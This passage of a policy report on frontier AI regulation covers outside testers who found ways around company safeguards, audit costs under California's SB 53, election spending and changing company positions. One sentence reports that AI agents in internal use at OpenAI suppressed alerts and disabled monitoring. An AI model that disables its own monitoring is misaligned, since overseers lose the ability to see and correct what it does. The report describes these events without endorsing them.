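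| UK AI Security Institute | More than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI changed some products and retrained some filters | A summary |
| US and British government testers | Ways around Anthropic's safeguards, including one that worked on many kinds of request | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards | A summary |
| Amazon, 2026 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | The government restricted the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for a time | That the withdrawal happened, but not the full evidence |

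In the first four cases, outsiders found problems the companies considered worth fixing. No law required the companies to admit these testers or act on their findings. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix ChatGPT Agent quickly, since few customers would trust an agent that a stranger could take over. In the Fable case, the government used its power to change the release, apparently prompted by Amazon's finding.

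The list probably makes outside testing look more effective than it is. Companies like to publicise faults they have repaired, and testers bound by confidentiality can't easily publicise those a company ignored. There is no public count of how many findings developers receive, act on or reject. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 after government testers had got past its safeguards, so a bad result does not necessarily delay a launch.

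It is harder to credit evaluators with the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face breach, because the company had already been publicly embarrassed by the time METR and Redwood reported. OpenAI said it was introducing stricter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and faster intervention when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The two groups could not confirm that these changes worked, because they had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. In October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press.

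### What compliance costs

Reliable figures on cost are scarce. The most detailed estimates for audits are still the rough ones by Brundage and colleagues, which range from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million a year. They leave out the time a developer's own staff would spend on an audit.

Critics commonly object that such costs favour large firms. Writing a framework or preparing for an audit takes much the same work whether a company earns $600 million or $60 billion a year, so the smaller company spends a larger share of its income on it. It may also lack the lawyers and safety staff that bigger rivals already employ.

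Supporters reply that the laws exempt small companies from most duties. SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million is meant to spare smaller companies while covering the largest developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). For a company just above that threshold, a $500,000 audit would cost about 0.1 percent of revenue, and a $5 million audit about 1 percent. Neither sum is large next to the cost of training a frontier model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53, which requires no audit, a "very light-touch approach".

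The exemption resolves the objection for startups, but like the FRONTIER Act's tiers, it lets a well-funded developer with little revenue avoid most of the duties.

Although the AEI is a free-market think tank, its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. The AEI's support suggests that the current state laws are cheap enough to comply with that they are uncontroversial. Compulsory audits and approval before release would cost more, and their effect on competition is untested.

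### Election money and changed positions

AI companies and their leaders also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules over state laws, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. These sums cover only the early part of the campaign, and they do not measure whether the money changed any result.

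A company's staff and its leaders can support different sides. Mission Local reported that Wiener's campaign benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI itself had opposed his first bill.

OpenAI's public position has changed considerably since then. In August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request came a month after the Hugging Face breach, so the breach and the publicity around it are a more likely cause than any change in the law. Stricter rules would also bind competitors that disclose less.

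Anthropic has supported mandatory transparency for longer, but its federal proposals on enforcement became much stricter between October and the end of November 2026.

Other developers have changed less visibly. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through several industry groups and that xAI took no public position on SB 53. Both companies have since promised outside checks under the White House accord.
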